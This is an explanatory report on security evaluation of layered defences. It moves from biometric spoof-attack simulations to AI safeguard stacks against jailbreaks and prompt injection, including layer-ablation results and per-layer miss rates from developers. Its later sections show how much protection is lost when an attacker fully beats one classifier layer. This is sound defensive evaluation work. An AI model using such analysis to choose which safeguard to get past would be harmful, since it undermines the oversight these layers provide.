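Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call the general approach a what-if analysis. The designer writes down what an attacker wants, knows and can change, creates the test data such an attacker would produce, and remeasures the system's errors. In one example, a face-and-fingerprint system accepted 90% of genuine clients and 0.1% of ordinary impostors. When the researchers simulated perfect forgeries, it accepted 10% of impostors with a forged face and about 70% of those with a forged fingerprint.

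The same approach works for text filters. The researchers trained eight spam filters that were about equally accurate on ordinary email, then simulated spammers who could change a limited number of words in each message. The filters' accuracy fell at very different rates. One filter did best however many words the spammers changed, but a designer who tested only on ordinary email would have had no reason to choose it.

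Most real forgeries aren't perfect. In their 2016 study, Biggio and colleagues therefore simulated each forged score as

S_F = αS_G + (1 − α)S_I.

Here S_G is a genuine client's score picked at random, S_I is an ordinary impostor's, and α is the quality of the forgery, from 0 to 1. The simulations described earlier gave every forgery the same α, but this one lets it vary from one forgery to the next. The evaluation has four steps:

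1. Choose which matchers the impostor attacks and how good the forgeries are.
2. Replace the impostors' scores on those matchers with simulated ones, and leave their other scores unchanged.
3. Combine the scores as usual and measure how many impostors the system accepts.
4. Repeat with weaker and stronger forgeries, and with other matchers under attack.

To set the strengths, the researchers sorted the known forgeries of each trait into three groups.

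| Group | Fingerprints: average α | Fingerprints with α above 0.5 | Faces: average α | Faces with α above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.08 | 0.3% | 0.38 | 0.01% |
| Medium | 0.23 | 12% | 0.78 | 90% |
| Strong | 0.40 | 36% | 0.91 | 99% |

The weak faces and the strong fingerprints had nearly the same average quality, but the fingerprints varied much more. As a result, more than a third of the fingerprints got over halfway to a genuine score, while almost none of the faces did. A simulation based only on averages would probably have underestimated how many fingerprints got that far.

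In the 2016 tests with real forgeries, the acceptance rates almost always fell within the range the simulation predicted. But that range covered everything from nearly useless forgeries to nearly perfect ones, so the result is only weak evidence that the method can predict a new attack. The method is more useful for finding which trait a system depends on most.

### Weighing ordinary impostors against forgers

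A designer who wants to compare fusion rules has to decide how much forgers matter relative to ordinary impostors. Biggio and colleagues combine the acceptance rates into one weighted error:

weighted error = π₀ × FAR + Σ πₐ × SFARₐ, with FRR ≤ FRR_max.

The weight π₀ is the assumed share of impostors who forge nothing, and πₐ is the share who use attack a, such as a strong fake fingerprint. The weights add up to 1. The designer looks for the rule with the lowest weighted error among those that keep false rejections within the limit. Without that limit, rejecting everybody would give the lowest possible weighted error, zero.

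In their case study, half of the impostors forged nothing, a quarter forged a fingerprint and a quarter forged a face. The limit on false rejections was 2%, so the designer had to minimise

½ FAR + ¼ (SFAR_fingerprint + SFAR_face), with FRR ≤ 2%.

Against simulated strong forgeries, the product rule accepted 30.6% of people with a forged fingerprint, 37.9% of those with a forged face and almost no ordinary impostors. Its weighted error was therefore a quarter of the sum of the first two rates, or 17.1%.

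The weights are the least certain part of this calculation, since a designer rarely knows how often impostors will forge each trait.

### Fusion rules that allow for forgery

A spoof-aware likelihood ratio rule uses data on simulated forgers as well as ordinary impostors. A high fingerprint score with a poor face score then becomes fairly common among impostors, so it is weaker evidence that the person is genuine. Biggio and colleagues did the same with a support vector machine (SVM), a method that learns a boundary between genuine and impostor scores from examples.

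The table shows the average weighted error of six rules, with the standard deviation across the 25 runs.

| Rule | Forgeries assumed in its design | Simulated strong forgeries | Real forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | None | 17.1% ± 4.7 | 7.1% ± 4.8 |
| Likelihood ratio | None | 23.4% ± 4.8 | 10.2% ± 6.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | Perfect | 25.8% ± 5.0 | 13.7% ± 8.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | Strong | 19.7% ± 4.8 | 8.8% ± 7.6 |
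| SVM | None | 25.7% ± 4.7 | 11.9% ± 6.2 |
| SVM | Strong | 14.0% ± 2.5 | 9.3% ± 9.4 |

The spoof-aware SVM did best against the simulated strong forgeries, with a weighted error of 14.0% compared with 17.1% for the plain product rule. Against real forgeries that the designers had not seen, the product rule did better, with an error of 7.1% compared with 9.3% for the SVM.

Spoof-aware design that allowed for strong forgeries still reduced the average error of both the likelihood ratio rule and the SVM, on simulated and real forgeries. The product rule had a lower error to begin with. The difference of 2.2 points on real forgeries is also small next to standard deviations of 4.8 and 9.4.

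The SVM did worse overall than the product rule because of forged faces. It accepted 19.1% of people with a real forged face, compared with 4.9% for the product rule. It did better on forged fingerprints, accepting 17.9% compared with 23.4%. On these averages, the SVM would be the better choice if more than about 72% of forgers chose to forge the fingerprint.

### The cost of preparing for the wrong attack

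Biggio and colleagues trained the spoof-aware SVM on forged faces that scored, on average, 91% of the way to genuine ones. The actual forgeries scored only 33% of the way. The spoof-aware SVM accepted an average of 19.1% of them, while an SVM trained without any forgeries accepted 5.5%, so preparing for much better forgeries may have made the system worse at rejecting these. However, the 19.1% rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29.5 percentage points.

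A fixed limit on false rejections makes this kind of loss possible. The rule has to accept 98% of genuine clients, whatever attack the designer expects. If the designer makes it stricter about one combination of scores, it rejects some genuine clients with that combination and has to become more lenient about other combinations. That leniency helps some impostors whether or not anyone attempts the expected attack.

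The earlier example of two equally accurate matchers shows roughly how large the loss is. Suppose half of the impostors forge nothing and the rest forge one trait. If the forgeries are perfect, the AND rule has a weighted error of about 15% and the sum rule about 24%, so a designer who expects perfect forgeries would choose the AND rule. But if the forgeries score only a third of the way from an impostor's score to a genuine one, the AND rule's error is about 11% and the sum rule's is about 4%.

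The table shows that the likelihood ratio rule designed for perfect forgeries did worse than the ordinary version against real ones. It accepted 0.4% of ordinary impostors instead of almost none. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by tuning a classifier against one family of jailbreaks and using up all the false refusals they can tolerate on that family.

### Checking that a trait is live

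Engineers can also add a liveness check, which tests whether a trait comes from a living person. Some checks measure a physical sign such as pulse or sweat. Others look for flaws in the image, such as missing detail in a fake fingerprint or the flatness of a photographed face. According to Wild and colleagues, fingerprint checks that look for flaws depend heavily on the sensor and the material of the fake, and new materials continue to cause difficulties for them.

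The standard system uses liveness as a veto, rejecting a sample that looks fake before comparing it with the stored template. Wild and colleagues instead give each sample two scores, one for liveness and one for the match. Their method finds the median of these pairs, discards any pair more than a distance φ from it, and averages the rest. The result is an ordinary average when φ is very large and the median alone when φ is very small.

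Suppose the method uses only match scores, and an impostor's own traits score 0.20, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, while a forged finger scores 0.95. The ordinary average is 0.38. The median is 0.25, so with φ set to 0.3 the method discards the forged finger's score and the average falls to 0.24.

The method fails if most of the traits are forged. If three forged traits score 0.95 and the impostor's own two traits score 0.20 and 0.25, the median is 0.95. The method then discards the impostor's own traits, which raises the average from 0.66 to 0.95. Wild and colleagues therefore designed it for attacks on no more than half of the samples.

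Like the fake detectors described earlier, liveness checks can increase false rejections. Biggio and colleagues regard liveness checks and spoof-aware fusion as complementary. The closest equivalent to a liveness check in an AI stack is a classifier trained to recognise jailbreaks, because it looks for signs of a disguised request.

### Switching off one AI safeguard

Researchers can test an AI stack for the loss of a layer by switching the layer off and rerunning the tests, a method called ablation. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that the developers of 16 had measured layers by removing or isolating them. Only one paper fully explained what happened to the inputs that the missing layer would have checked.

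That detail can change the result completely. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested BARBICAN, a gateway from their research group that screens AI agents' tool calls. Its early stages send uncertain inputs to a classifier called the arbitrator, which received 7,453 of the 25,000 test prompts. If the arbitrator doesn't settle a case, the gateway normally blocks the input.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions that changed |
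|---|---|
| Off, and the gateway treats its inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Off, and its inputs stay unresolved | 135 |
| Off, and the gateway uses its own backup rule | 12 |
| On, but always answers "harmless" | 140 |
| On, but always answers "malicious" | 12 |

The arbitrator seems to matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what "off" means. The figure of 674 is misleading because treating the inputs as allowed also disables the rule that blocks unresolved cases. That rule, not the classifier, provided most of the lost protection.

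The row in which the arbitrator always answers "harmless" best shows what an attacker gains by defeating that layer. The arbitrator receives its usual inputs and everything around it works normally, but its answer is always the one the attacker wants. This is like giving every impostor a perfect fake finger. In BARBICAN, this change let through 140 more of the 12,500 attacks, or about 1%, so the gateway depended very little on the arbitrator.

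A better arbitrator made little difference either. After the researchers fixed a fault that had made the classifier worse than chance, the gateway blocked 41 fewer attacks. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger public one changed only 16 decisions. Putting the stronger classifier in an earlier stage instead changed 1,015 decisions, and the gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts.

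This happened because about 97% of the arbitrator's inputs were attacks, and the gateway's other rules blocked all but 152 inputs whatever the arbitrator answered. Those 152 were all attacks, so even a perfect classifier in its place could not have released any legitimate requests.

BARBICAN performed poorly on an independent set of examples, stopping only 31% of attacks and blocking 18% of harmless inputs. But Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found the same pattern in a simulated cascade of public classifiers whenever nearly everything that reached the later classifier was an attack. When that classifier received a balanced mix of attacks and harmless inputs and could release most of it, switching it off had an effect similar in size to fixing its answer.

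Setting one layer to always return "harmless" only partly tests the loss of that layer, because the test prompts stay the same. An attacker who disguises a prompt to get it past one layer also changes what the other layers receive. The developer therefore also needs to test the stack with new attacks, made by people who know that one layer will always return "harmless".

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes switching off permission filtering, validation and user confirmation one at a time and recording how each change affects every safety metric, but it leaves the full study to future work. The design omits a fourth layer, which limits the data an agent can reach, because the test settings can't turn it off.

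### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps. Developers should state what their safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The evidence can include attacks on all the safeguards together or on individual components, and outsiders should gather or assess some of it. The institute's summary doesn't include testing the safeguards with one component disabled.

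The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly distinguishes tests of individual safeguards from tests of integrated systems in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025). Testing safeguards individually helps to locate a weak component, while testing them together can reveal problems between components that work correctly on their own.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues comes closer to a test with one layer missing, because its main red-team exercise runs without real account bans. But the developer then adds the estimated effect of bans, so the final result applies to the full set of safeguards.

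The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, sets a more general expectation. Companies that sign it recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their measures work. The NIST draft described earlier is voluntary, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

OpenAI's framework calls for an internal Safeguards Report. According to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the report should match each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it and detail how well they work. A developer could meet these requirements without finding out what happens when one safeguard fails.

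### What developers' figures reveal

Developers have published results for single layers, such as OpenAI's tests of trained refusals with the other safeguards off, and for whole stacks, such as Anthropic's red-teaming. Results for a stack that has lost one layer are harder to find, but readers can work some out from other figures. For example, if OpenAI's scan catches a case whenever either of its two checks does, the result for one check alone is also the result for the scan without the other.

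| System | Layer lost | Harmful cases that got through all layers | Harmful cases that got through without that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scan for GPT-5.6, biology | Check on answers | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| OpenAI's scan for GPT-5.6, biology | Check on prompts | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI's scan for GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | Check on answers | 19.4% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI's scan for GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | Check on prompts | 19.4% | 20.2% |
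| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Output classifier | 0.5% | 2% |
| Yang's rules and four AI judges | Rules | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards | Guard model | 2% | 57% |

Only the last row comes from new attacks on the smaller stack. OpenAI and Yang used fixed cases, and Anthropic reused prompts people had written to attack its classifiers. An adaptive attacker could design an attack for the smaller stack, so the other six rows probably understate what that attacker would gain by beating a layer.

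Anthropic added its layers in one order, with the output classifier last, so its results show the effect of losing the output classifier but not of losing the input classifier.

The most important missing figures are for layers that control what reaches other layers. There seems to be no public figure for how much would get through OpenAI's scan if its topic classifiers labelled everything harmless, or through Anthropic's production cascade if its probe always gave a low score. The later check would then receive almost nothing, so either figure would show how much the rest of the stack could stop. No leading developer appears to have published results from red-teaming a commercial stack with one layer disabled.

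Developers have a reason to keep such results private, because attackers could use them to decide which layer to work on first. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the justification for safeguards with relevant outsiders and possibly publishing a redacted version. A developer could likewise give an evaluator the test result for each named layer and publish only the worst result, without naming the layer.

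### Measurements to ask for

Anyone assessing a layered system could ask for the following measurements, taken with the thresholds that the developer uses in the real product.

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Miss rate and false refusal rate of each layer alone | Which layer is the least accurate |
| Success rate of the same attacks with no safeguards | How many attacks fail because of the safeguards, and how many would have failed anyway |
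| Success rate of attacks designed for the whole stack | How well the layers work together against someone who has studied them |
| Miss rate with each layer in turn fixed at "harmless" | How much protection remains once an attacker has completely beaten that layer |
| Success rate of new attacks on the stack with that layer still fixed | Whether the remaining layers hold when the attacker can concentrate on them |
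| What happens to a request when a layer is off or unavailable | Whether a test measured the loss of the layer or of the rules around it, and whether an outage leaves requests unchecked |
| Share of harmful requests that the first stage of a cascade clears | The lowest miss rate the cascade could reach, even with a perfect later stage |
| Number of legitimate requests that a later stage can release | How many false refusals a better classifier in that position could prevent |
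| False refusal rate of the whole stack, with and without each layer | What each layer costs legitimate users |
| Results for weak and strong attacks, including kinds the developer did not design for | Whether the protection extends beyond the attacks the developer expected |
| Time, attempts and accounts needed for each success | Whether monitoring and bans have a chance to work before the harm is done |
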